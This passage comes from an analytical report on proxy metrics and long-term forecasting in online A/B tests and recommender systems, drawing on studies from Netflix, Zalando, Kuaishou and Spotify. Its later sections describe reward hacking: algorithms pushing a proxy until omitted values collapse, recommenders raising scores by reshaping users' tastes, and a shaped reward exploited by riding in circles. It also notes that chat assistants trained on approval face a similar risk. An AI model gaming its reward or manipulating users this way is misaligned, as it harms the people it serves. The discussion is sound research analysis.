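The assumptions are also strong. Someone who has used a service every day for years and someone who tried it yesterday are both active this week, but the first is much more likely to be active next week. To account for this, the company can describe each user's state in more detail, such as how often they visited last month. Gradual learning is harder to deal with. Google's users took months to become less willing to click on ads, so the rules estimated in the first two weeks would no longer have applied in the third month.

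Hartog and colleagues propose learning from many past experiments instead, treating each experiment rather than each user as one observation. Their method selects past experiments with daily effects similar to those in the new test and uses them to predict the long-term effect from the short-term ones. If an effect of 1.0% in similar tests typically grew to 1.5%, the company would forecast that a new effect of 0.8% will grow to 1.2%. The past changes stayed in place throughout their tests, so the forecast includes the usual consequences of a lasting change, even if short-term behaviour doesn't capture all of them.

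Hartog and colleagues tried this on 196 experiments from the food delivery company DoorDash. They used the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55, and report that the method beat competing ones. The effects also varied less from day to day than the outcomes did.

This approach needs a large collection of long experiments, and tests that ended on day 55 cannot show what happens in month six. It also assumes that the effect of the new change will develop as the effects of the old ones did. Suppose sensational titles raise clicks for 20 days exactly as better articles did in earlier tests. If clicks are the only measure, the method will match the two and forecast lasting growth, even if users are already losing trust.

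## Choosing and checking short-term measures with past experiments

A company with hundreds of finished A/B tests can use them to find out which short-term measures to trust. It plots each test as a dot, with its estimated effect on a short-term measure, such as clicks, on the horizontal axis and its estimated effect on a long-term outcome, such as visits in month six, on the vertical axis. If the dots lie near a rising line, changes that raised clicks usually raised later visits too. The line's slope is the number of extra later visits that went with each extra click, and the company can use it to forecast the long-term effect of a new change.

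Learning from past experiments should be better than learning from individual users, because random assignment gives both groups about the same amount of free time. The groups never match exactly, though, and the small differences between them cause the main error in this method.

### Tests with no effect that seem to agree

Placebo tests show the error. An analyst shuffles the users from a past test into two random groups and compares them as if one had received a change. The true effect on every measure is zero, but one group usually has slightly more heavy users by chance, and heavy users both click more in week one and visit more in month six. The "treatment" group therefore tends to score higher on both measures or lower on both, and after a few hundred shuffles the plotted results form a rising line. Sigerson and colleagues warn that analysts will find strong relations between metrics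 in this way even though none of the tests had an effect.

This line has the same slope as a line through individual users. If people who click once more in week one make 0.8 more visits in month six, the line through the placebo tests will also have a slope of 0.8 visits per click. The company used experiments to avoid comparing heavy users with light ones, but the test groups differ by chance in their mix of the two, so the slope still reflects that comparison.

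Real tests mix true effects with this noise. With many tests of equal size, the slope comes out as:

slope = (C + c/n) / (V + v/n)

V is the variance of the true effects on clicks across tests, and C is the covariance between the true effects on clicks and on visits, which measures how much they rise and fall together. v and c are the same quantities for the noise in a test with one million users per group, and n is the number of users per group in millions.

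In an invented example, suppose a company mostly tests sensational titles, and each extra click they bring reduces later visits by 0.5. Let V = 1, C = −0.5, v = 2 and c = 1.6.

| Users per group | Top of the formula | Bottom of the formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 | 3 | +0.37 |
| 10 million | −0.34 | 1.2 | −0.28 |
| 100 million | −0.484 | 1.02 | −0.47 |
| No noise | −0.5 | 1 | −0.50 |

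With a million users per group, the company would conclude that clicks are good for later visits. Running more tests of the same size would make it more confident in this wrong conclusion.

In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) found the same distortion in 96 comparisons from Netflix. When they repeated the analysis with only some of the users from each experiment, the slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

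In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues at Google report that, for many candidate measures in a recommendation system, the noise had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. They also give an artificial example in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or about 0.53, so a poor measure looks fairly good.

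Published work can make the same mistake. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a score for the reliability of proxy metrics and tries it on 50 "tests" made by cutting one advertising trial into random slices. Every slice has the same treatment and the same kind of people, so the true effects do not vary across slices and cannot produce a correlation. The correlation of 0.42 between the estimated effects on site visits and on conversions must therefore come from shared noise, but it counts towards the score.

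### Removing the shared noise

Larger tests are the simplest remedy because the noise terms shrink as n grows, but they leave fewer users for other tests. A company could instead fit the line using only tests with large effects, where noise matters less, but the line would then depend on a few unusual changes and might not describe ordinary ones.

Splitting each test in two removes the shared noise without adding users. The company randomly divides the people in each test into two halves, each containing some users with the change and some without. It measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on visits in the other, so a chance excess of heavy users in one half affects only one of the two measurements.

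The slope now has the right sign but is still too shallow, because noise in the effect on clicks spreads the dots sideways. In the example with a million users per group, halving the users doubles the noise variance from 2 to 4, and the slope becomes −0.5 / (1 + 4), or −0.1. To correct the size, the company can measure the effect on clicks in both halves and use the covariance between the two measurements as the denominator. The halves have only the true effect in common, so this covariance is 1 and the slope is −0.5.

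Bibaut and colleagues describe a refined version that sets each user's data against the effect estimated from everyone else in the same test. It uses all the data but takes a lot of computing. Netflix therefore uses a cheaper correction, which estimates the noise and subtracts it. The correlation between clicks and visits among users is easy to measure precisely across the whole user base, and dividing by the size of a test gives the noise to expect in that test. In the example, the analyst subtracts 1.6 from the top of the formula and 2 from the bottom:

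(1.1 − 1.6) / (3 − 2) = −0.5

On the Netflix data, this typically reduced the bias by about 63%. Bibaut and colleagues had no independent record of the true effects, so they used the corrected result from the full-sized tests as their benchmark. The correction makes the answer depend less on test size, but the comparison would not reveal an error that affects tests of every size.

Correcting for noise cannot recover effects that bypass the short-term measure, such as a loss of trust. If these effects are unrelated to the effects on clicks, subtracting the noise still gives the right value for a click, but forecasts will omit them. If sensational titles always raise clicks and reduce trust, the slope combines the value of a click with the harm from lost trust. A company could use that slope to judge another sensational title, but using it would undervalue a better article that earns the same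 number of clicks. Most of Sigerson and colleagues' participants likewise thought that a forecast learned from one class of experiments, such as notification tests, could be very misleading for another, such as ranking tests.

Companies also want to combine many short-term measures but often have too few long experiments to do so. With 40 measures and 30 long experiments, for example, ordinary regression cannot find a unique set of weights. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) recommends regularised regression, which penalises large weights so that no single measure counts for much without strong evidence. In the paper's theory and simulations, this did substantially better than picking the measures most correlated with the outcome.

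A 2026 Meta case study by Day and colleagues combines the two ideas. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the method treats past experiments as instruments, meaning that it uses the differences that random assignment created and ignores those between kinds of users. It then fits a regularised model that predicts the long-term effects of new experiments. Sigerson and colleagues describe the method in one sentence and give no results, so their account is evidence that a large platform considers the approach worthwhile, but it doesn't show how well the method forecasts.

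### When the correction makes the choice worse

A company that only wants to choose the best of several measures does not need the exact slope for each. Provenzano (2026) argues in *The Noise Is the Signal* that removing the noise can do harm in this case. The paper, from the online fashion retailer Zalando, uses 262 experiments and 69 candidate measures.

In Provenzano's example, the true effects on measure A have a covariance of 1.0 with the long-term effects, compared with 0.8 for measure B, so A is the better measure. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's. Without a correction, the company compares 2.0 with 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction reduces the gap to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same. The company therefore needs 16 times as many experiments to rank the two measures as reliably as it could with the larger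 gap.

The shared noise helps here because the better measure also has more of it. To check whether this is usual, Provenzano used the split-test method to measure agreement without the shared noise. Measures with a strong noise correlation tended to have high agreement too, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put two measures in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulations, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%. Results on held-out real experiments followed the same pattern, but no single difference was statistically significant.

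Netflix and Zalando face different problems. Only about a tenth of the variation in Zalando's measured long-term effects came from true effects, whereas Bibaut and colleagues' simulations assumed almost no noise in the long-term outcome. The direction of the relation between short-term and long-term effects also matters. With clickbait, people who click more also buy more, but the changes that raise clicks can reduce purchases, so the noise makes clicks look like a good measure when they are not. A company can find out which situation it is in by splitting its past tests. It needs the correction in either case to forecast the size of an effect.

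### Quick measures and well-aligned ones

A good proxy metric detects effects reliably (sensitivity) and moves in the same direction as the long-term outcome (directionality), but these two qualities often conflict. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) compared 70 measures across more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system, with daily active users (DAU) as the long-term outcome. The measures that detected effects most often tended to be the least correlated with long-term DAU. Short-term DAU had the highest correlation and detected the fewest effects.

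Tripuraneni and colleagues combine both qualities in one number:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true short-term and long-term effects across tests. Signal is the variance of the true short-term effects, and noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effects. The result is the correlation between the measured short-term effect and the true long-term effect.

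Suppose that clicks have an r of 0.5 and sessions per user an r of 0.9. In a test with a million users per group, noise is equal to signal for clicks but 24 times as large for sessions. In larger tests the noise shrinks in proportion:

| Users per group | Quality of clicks | Quality of sessions per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 10 million | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.81 |

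The company should use clicks in tests with fewer than about nine million users per group and sessions in larger ones. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that the measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π. At a million users per group, that chance is 62% for clicks and 56% for sessions. At 100 million, it reaches 80% for sessions but levels off at 67% for clicks, because more data does not improve their alignment.

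A weighted mix of measures can do better than any one of them. Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the weights separately for each size of test and evaluated the mix on tests they had not used to fit it, from a set of 307. Its quality was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best of its three components. A quality of 0.30 gives the right sign only about 60% of the time, by the formula above. Many of the mistakes would involve changes with almost no effect, where getting the sign wrong does little harm.

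Zito and colleagues leave more of the choice to managers. They look for "Pareto optimal" mixes, meaning that no other mix is better on one quality without being worse on the other. The company then picks one of these. In more than 500 later experiments, their chosen proxy detected effects 8.5 times as often as short-term DAU did. When long-term DAU changed significantly, the proxy also changed significantly 72% of the time, compared with 40% for short-term DAU.

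The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to long-term DAU in those experiments, and Zito and colleagues report that it did so in fewer than 1% of experiments in other analyses. But they define "long-term" as the last seven days of a 30-day experiment. If effects on DAU take a month to reach half their final size, as Sigerson and colleagues' participants found on social media, the long-term figure misses more than half the effect.

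Sometimes a test measures both the proxy and the outcome it stands for, but the outcome is noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how much weight to give each. In an example from a Netflix programme, clicks are the proxy for plays. About 60% of the versions tested significantly changed clicks, but only about 25% significantly changed plays. With five million users per group, the best mix gives clicks 52% of the weight. With fewer than about two million, clicks get all the weight, and with 25 million, plays get about 90%.

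Chou's simulations also show why a company should not rely on a proxy alone in a very large test. Some changes raise clicks but leave plays unchanged. A small test often misses the rise in clicks, but a huge one detects it almost every time, and the company then launches a useless change. The share of worthless changes that pass therefore increases with the size of the test, unless the proxy matches the outcome perfectly. Chou recommends more and smaller tests when the proxy is good, and fewer and larger ones when it is poor.

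### Netflix's check on 200 tests

A company can also judge a launch rule directly by applying it to past tests and adding up the long-term effects of the changes the rule would have selected. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments (2025)* describes how Netflix did this with 123 past tests of features meant to raise engagement. A new proxy metric performed better than the old one. Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

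*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest published check of a long-term forecast. The 200 tests compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. The forecast was an autosurrogate, which uses early values of the long-term measure itself. A simple linear model used each member's daily values from the first 14 days to predict the daily average over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the forecast and the actual 63-day result led to the same conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither).

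The forecast and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the forecast would have launched, 79% showed a significant gain after 63 days, and none of the rest showed a significant loss. However, the forecast identified only 65% of the versions with a significant gain after 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worth using even if they miss a third of the improvements. At a 65% success rate, a company needs about 1.5 times as many tests to find the same number of improvements, and running each test for two weeks instead of two months could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the company has enough good ideas to fill the extra tests, that running them costs almost nothing and that the gains add up.

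The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions had no detectable effect. About 79% of the paper's 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 79% of the results and 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, as the paper reports, the two methods could agree at most 92.5% of the time. The 79% for launches and the 65% for improvements found are more informative.

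*PROXIMA* is an extreme case of the same problem. Amudala reports that in 80 simulated tests, launch decisions based on early measures agreed with those based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time. But the long-term outcome supported launching in 79 of the tests, and the best early measures supported it in all 80, so a company would have scored the same by launching everything without any measurements.

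Some of the agreement between Netflix's 14-day and 63-day results was also inevitable, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and both results came from the same members. If a group happened to contain unusually keen viewers, the change would have looked good on both day 14 and day 63, and the check would have counted this as a success. At Zalando, Provenzano measured how much a similar overlap inflates a method's estimated benefit. The estimated benefit of choosing measures without a correction was 0.249 when the decision and the result were based on different customers, and 0.562 when they were based on the same customers.

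A forecast can also lead to the same decision as the true result but be far off on the size of the effect. Suppose a forecast predicts a gain of 3% and the true gain is 0.5%. If both are statistically significant, they count as a match, but a company that accepted more ads to gain 3% would have made a bad trade. Zhang and colleagues found that the forecast errors averaged close to zero, but very large errors were more common than a bell curve would predict.

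### How often effects change sign

Most of Sigerson and colleagues' participants did not consider sign reversals a common problem, and thought that publications exaggerate them because they make interesting stories. The participants had seen many experiments that their companies never published. Microsoft's researchers reported something similar in 2012, when they could not find one experiment in which a significant effect in one direction became significant in the other. This is a strict test, however, because few effects on a noisy measure such as sessions per user are significant even once.

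The participants named three areas where reversals are more common. The first is changes to the signals a service uses to judge content quality or relevance, as in the clickbait tests at Facebook and YouTube. The second is heavy monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing tests affected by what Airbnb, the home rental site, calls lead-day bias. The best price for a night depends on how many days remain before the stay. If a new strategy sets higher prices for distant nights and lowers them as the date approaches, a short test may record the early bookings the strategy loses but end before the later ones arrive.

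Changes in the size of an effect are much more common. At Pinterest, an image-sharing service, a test of badges raised the number of daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. At YouTube, more varied recommendations on the home page increased the number of daily viewers, and the effect kept growing for more than four months. A shrinking or growing effect can change a decision when the company has to weigh the gain against a downside.

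If effects rarely change sign over time, a simple forecast can work well, and the participants agreed that the autosurrogate is often hard to beat. Companies also like it because anyone can see why it moved, whereas managers lose trust in a complicated index they can't explain. But the participants mostly judged it by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect. Zito and colleagues' results suggest that it also misses many changes when the outcome is noisy, since short-term DAU detected only 40% of the significant changes in long-term DAU.

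Some outcomes hardly have an autosurrogate. A one-week test has no early version of monthly active users, and a traveller who books once a year will probably book nothing during the test. Sigerson and colleagues also list as difficult cases radical product changes and services where short-term revenue conflicts with engagement. Early revenue is therefore a doubtful guide to later revenue in tests of ad load.

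An average over all tests can hide this risk. Suppose a company runs 950 ordinary tests, of which 0.5% reverse, and 50 tests of ads and content quality, of which 20% reverse. Overall, only about 1.5% of its tests reverse. Even a low rate can lead to repeated mistakes on large platforms, which run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. If a platform ran 10,000 experiments, launched a tenth of the changes it tested, and 1% of those launches reversed, it would make ten such mistakes a year.

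The participants' view also rests on a selective set of tests. Teams usually stop a test early if it shows a large effect, especially a bad one, and they keep long holdouts for their most important changes. In Facebook's year-long notification test, use fell at first, and a team with ordinary rules might have ended the test then. Any test stopped this way might have reversed if it had continued. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little systematic public evidence on how effects develop.

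Most of the long-term results used to check short-term measures also cover fairly short periods. Netflix measured outcomes over 63 days, which is long enough to reveal a novelty effect that fades within weeks, but at Pandora the effect of ads on listening kept growing for 12 to 15 months. Netflix also tested personalisation algorithms rather than ads, so the success of its two-week forecast is weak evidence about the effects of a heavier ad load.

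Zito and colleagues recommend checking a proxy with a holdout group of users who get none of the changes the company launched because of that proxy. Suppose 20 launches were each predicted to raise DAU by 0.2%, or about 4% in total, but after a year DAU is only 1% higher than in the holdout. The company then knows that the proxy overestimated the total gain, but not which launches fell short. Some shortfall is normal, because a company launches the changes that looked best, and some of them looked good by luck. If DAU is lower than in the holdout, luck is a less likely explanation, and at least some of the launches have probably driven users away.

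## What changes when an algorithm optimises the measure directly

In most of the tests described so far, people designed a change and then used a proxy metric to help decide whether to keep it. A recommendation algorithm can also be trained with the metric as its reward, the number that training tries to maximise. Training tries an enormous number of settings and keeps those that raise the metric, even if they produce behaviour that no designer would have thought of. A proxy that forecast loyalty well for changes designed by people may forecast it badly for changes found through training.

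Sigerson and colleagues point out that a system which trains on incoming data can keep changing even if no engineer touches it. The version a company tests and approves in March may behave differently by September, so the test becomes weaker evidence over time.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Anyone who picks the highest scorer from many options should expect it to be worse than its score. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of its ranking algorithm. Their true effects on visits follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and chance adds errors with the same spread. The version with the highest measured effect is probably both good and lucky. On average:

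true effect = measured effect × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

With equal spreads, the true effect is half the measured one. The best of 100 versions would typically appear to raise visits by 3.5% but actually raise them by 1.8%.

Testing more versions widens this gap but still helps. The best of 10,000 would appear to raise visits by 5.4% but really raise them by 2.7%. Even with 100 versions, the winner has about a 1% chance of reducing visits. Halving every estimate would not change which version the company chooses. Selection therefore exaggerates gains but rarely turns them into losses, although the exaggeration matters if the company accepted some other harm in return for the gain.

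Rare, large errors in a measure do more damage when an algorithm optimises it directly. Suppose bots have inflated the clicks on one video in 100,000. Someone choosing from 20 videos will rarely see one of these, but an algorithm choosing from ten million will put about 100 of them at the top of its list. Its first choice is no better than a random video. It is worse for users than a random video only if whatever raises the score also harms them.

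### When the measure leaves something out

That happens when a proxy omits something users value and the omitted thing competes with what the proxy counts. In an invented example, a results page has ten places, which the company fills with a ads and r relevant results. The page's long-term value to the company is:

value = a − 16/r

The first term is income from ads. The second is the cost of users leaving, which grows faster and faster as relevant results disappear.

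| Ads | Relevant results | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | −7 |

From two ads to six, adding ads increases value, so tests in that range would support using the number of ads as a proxy for value. An algorithm rewarded for the number of ads continues past six, to nine if the page must keep one relevant result, and leaves the company much worse off than at the start.

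*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this is a general problem. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources eventually force a choice between them. A designer gives the algorithm a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad overall. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because the hundredth ad adds less than the first but still takes up a slot. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, whatever the starting point or optimisation method, the algorithm eventually pushes overall value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can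 fall low enough.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among all those with at least a certain overall value. From there, the algorithm can still reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts. This raises the proxy score, so the highest-scoring of all possible states must fall below that overall value.

The second condition matters in practice. If the page in the example always had to keep four relevant results, the algorithm would stop at six ads, which is the best outcome.

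Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and space are limited, so increasing one attribute leaves less room for the others. If the proxy includes only the first two, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens with every other pair. In their formula, a proxy that weights two attributes equally ends with a total value of about 14, while an even balance of all four gives 20.

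The theorem doesn't give a time scale for the decline, and it applies only when the attributes really conflict. A service with easy improvements left can often improve every attribute at once, as Microsoft did when it blocked malware from inserting ads into Bing's pages. The risk is greater once those improvements have run out and the algorithm can raise its score only by making another attribute worse.

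One remedy is to stop the algorithm from changing whatever the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Guardrail metrics partly do this, but only for things a company can measure.

The other is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend counting the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, one more ad always adds 1, while one more relevant result adds roughly 16/r². That is 0.25 when there are eight relevant results, so the company should reward ads, and 4 when there are two, so it should reward relevance. This works only if the company updates the proxy faster than the algorithm can do damage, and if the algorithm lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises a counted one. If the second condition fails, the only safe choice is to switch the algorithm off at once.

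### A notification every seven days

A proxy can also fail because someone finds a new way to raise it, as happened when the weekly notifications broke the link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60. Suppose that in past tests, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 went with 0.6 extra points on day 60. The weekly notifications raise day-7 activity by ten points, so the company forecasts a gain of six points on day 60. But it sends them every seven days starting on day 7, so users get one on day 56 and another on day 63, but none on day 60. If some people have deleted the app in annoyance, the true effect on day 60 is negative, which is another surrogate paradox. If the company had chosen day 56 as its long-term measure, the notifications would have looked like a success because users receive one that day.

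A team has to think of this trick, but an algorithm that schedules notifications and is rewarded for day-7 activity would arrive at the same schedule by trial and error, without anyone intending to cheat. Sigerson and colleagues warn that, even without such tricks, forecasts learned from older notification tests can become outdated because companies keep changing the kinds of notification they test.

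### Raising the score by changing the users

In these examples, the users' tastes stay fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers algorithms that can change them, such as a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

Suppose an algorithm's predictions are right 70% of the time for people with broad interests and 90% of the time for people who read only one kind of story. If half the users belong to each group, its accuracy is 80%. If those with broad interests leave, or come to read only one kind of story, accuracy rises to 90% although the predictions for each type of reader are no better. Krueger and colleagues give inflammatory news as an example of content that can change who uses a service, since it may attract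 people with extreme views and put off moderates. For changes in the users themselves, they cite evidence that people who have seen a false story find it more believable later.

Training does not always exploit such an opportunity. If an algorithm learns only from the next click, it gets no credit for making tomorrow's clicks more predictable. Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests to find out when this protection fails. In one, an algorithm forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round, so a worse forecast now leads to better ones later.

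With ordinary training, the algorithm kept to the honest forecasts. The researchers then kept the same measure of success but added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make the odd forecast did better later and so were copied, which allowed the trick to spread.

They found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation was designed to include drift, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify it but doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people. They also tried moving the learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from users it had changed. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

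A company's A/B tests can have the same effect as population-based training. If engineers train ranking algorithms only on the next click, but launch the ones with the most engagement after a month, they favour any algorithm that happens to change users' tastes in ways that raise engagement within that month. Longer tests give such changes more time to raise engagement.

Changing someone's tastes isn't always harmful. A listener may discover jazz and be glad of it, and Krueger and colleagues do not want to stop good arguments from changing people's minds. But a reward based on clicks or visits is the same whether the change is welcome or unwelcome. A chat assistant trained on users' approval has a similar problem.

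### Why return visits are a difficult reward

If clicks are a poor reward, a company could train on return visits instead. This calls for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over a whole sequence of steps. It maximises:

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. At zero, only the immediate reward matters. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, a visit 60 days away has a weight of 0.002, so it has almost no effect on the algorithm's choices. At 0.99 the weight is 0.55. If the reward is a constant monthly margin and γ is the monthly retention rate, the sum is the lifetime-value formula from the start of the report.

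Return visits are a sparse reward, since someone may watch 50 videos before the algorithm gets one signal about whether they came back. That signal arrives hours or days later and doesn't show which videos mattered. It is also noisy, because people return or stay away for many reasons unrelated to the recommendations.

The noise means that learning takes a lot of data. Suppose that a better recommendation raises the chance of a click from 5% to 6%, and the chance of a visit the next day from 50% to 50.1%. By the formula given earlier, it takes about 7,600 users per group to detect the effect on clicks and four million to detect the effect on visits.

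### Extra rewards that don't change the goal

Engineers often deal with sparse rewards by adding smaller ones along the way. This technique, known as reward shaping, can go badly wrong. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

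In a simplified version, each step subtracts one point and reaching the goal adds 100. The designer then adds three points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains two points and a step back loses one, so the cyclist can gain a point each time by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards changes in it:

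extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the potential rises by three with each step towards the goal and γ is 1, a step forward earns three extra points and a step back loses them, so riding back and forth gains nothing. In general, each state's potential is added to the total once and subtracted once. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the algorithm's choices cannot affect. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is therefore the same with or without the extra rewards. Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from simple rescaling such as doubling every reward, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the problem.

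For a feed, the potential could be a forecast of the user's future visits. A video that raises the forecast from 20 visits to 21 earns one point, and a later video that lowers it to 20 loses the point. Even a poor forecast would leave the best policy unchanged, though it might slow learning. This is an advantage over training on the forecast alone, where the algorithm can exploit any error in the forecast.

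The guarantee holds only if the company keeps counting real visits. If it stops counting at the end of each session, the extra rewards add up to the change in the forecast during that session, and the algorithm is maximising a proxy again. Watch time is not a safe extra reward either. The algorithm keeps the points for a long session even if the user then stays away for a week, just as the cyclist kept its points for riding towards the goal.

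### Kuaishou's reward for coming back sooner

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, built one of the first large systems to train directly on return visits, described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023). Eight models predict responses such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app ranks videos by a weighted sum of these predictions. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the eight weights each time a user requests more videos. It is trained mainly to shorten the time between the end of one session and the start of the next.

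The researchers set γ to 1 within a session and 0.95 between sessions. If they had used 0.95 for every request, a choice made 50 requests before the user left would have received only 8% of the credit for a quick return. To reduce noise, they divided the actual time away by the predicted time. They also trained separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users would otherwise have dominated the learning.

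In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared the system with a standard method of searching for good weights. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often and the number of daily active users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher, or about one extra person for every 1,900 who would have returned anyway. Most of the measures rose slowly for 80 days, then sharply for 20. They do not explain the sudden rise, which is hard to attribute to gradual learning alone.

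The system also trained on extra rewards for watch time and interactions, because return visits come so late and people who give more of this feedback tend to return sooner. This is only a correlation, and the extra rewards are not of the safe kind. The final policy gives equal weight to the two goals, so it may favour a longer session even if the user returns slightly later. The test shows that the combined rewards improved retention, but not whether including watch time helped or hindered.

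### Spotify's 60-day forecasts

The music and podcast service Spotify simplified the problem by asking only whether people would keep returning to the podcast it recommended. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a score with two parts:

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days over the next two months)

Suppose one podcast has a 10% chance of a first listen and listeners usually return on two days, while another has a 6% chance and listeners usually return on nine. Counting the day of the first listen, the first podcast scores 0.3 expected listening days and the second 0.6, so the second ranks higher although fewer people will try it. Spotify used a fixed 60-day window instead of a discount factor, because a constant discount would wrongly imply that people leave at a constant rate.

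In a test with one recommendation per user, people spent 81% more time over 60 days on the podcast the new method recommended than the control group spent on theirs, even though fewer of them tried it. These figures exclude the 37% of users for whom every method chose the same podcast.

A larger test applied the method to a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks, and total podcast listening in week eight rose by 1.7%. This figure is more useful for judging the benefit to Spotify, because it accounts for any listening that shifted from other podcasts. The effect grew over many weeks, so an early measurement would have understated it.

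The method had to wait 60 days before it could learn anything about a new podcast. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues removed most of this delay in *Impatient Bandits* (2025). A bandit is an algorithm that tries several options and gradually favours those that do well. Theirs starts with the relationship between early and later listening in past podcasts, then updates its forecast for a new podcast every day. When there is little data on a podcast, the forecast stays close to the average for similar podcasts. This also corrects for luck, which tends to inflate the highest scores.

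In simulations with 200 podcasts, an algorithm that used only day-two listening kept making poor choices however long it ran. One that waited for full results learned nothing for the first 60 days. The new method, which drew on data from past podcasts, did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that received all 60 days of results immediately. Without that data, it did no better than the algorithm that waited.

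Spotify then tested the forecasts for two months among hundreds of millions of users. For recently released podcasts, each recommendation led to over 50% more listening time in the following 60 days than with the old method. For all podcasts on the row, the gain was over 10%, though first listens fell slightly. The live version ranked podcasts by their forecasts and did not deliberately try uncertain ones, so the test is evidence for the forecasts rather than for the full bandit. The results also cover only listening that began with a click on the row, and don't show whether people stayed with Spotify longer.

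### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a single reward, and some teams still optimise over fairly short periods. *RecoMind* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the length of one session on a video service. In a test with 40 million users, views rose by 8.85%, but this doesn't show whether people came back more often.

Other teams train their models on signs of a longer-lasting relationship with users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest trained a model to favour posts that people would save and later return to. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on saved posts rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Those clicks are close to what the model was trained to increase, so the rise is weaker evidence about retention.

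Kuaishou's recommendation system has rewarded the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a video maker. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that this raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates a gain of about 0.02% with millions of additional users, which can't be right, because Kuaishou would need about 4.8 billion users for 0.021% to be even one million people.

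The largest reported gain in retention comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping service. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on Taobao's home page and uses clicks as part of its reward. In a 30-day test, seven-day retention rose by 3.73% and orders by 10.31%. A system trained partly on a short-term reward also improved a longer-term measure. But the test compared the whole new system with the old one, so better suggestions from a stronger language model could explain the gain. For a separate ten-day test of daily training on clicks, the paper reports only views and clicks.

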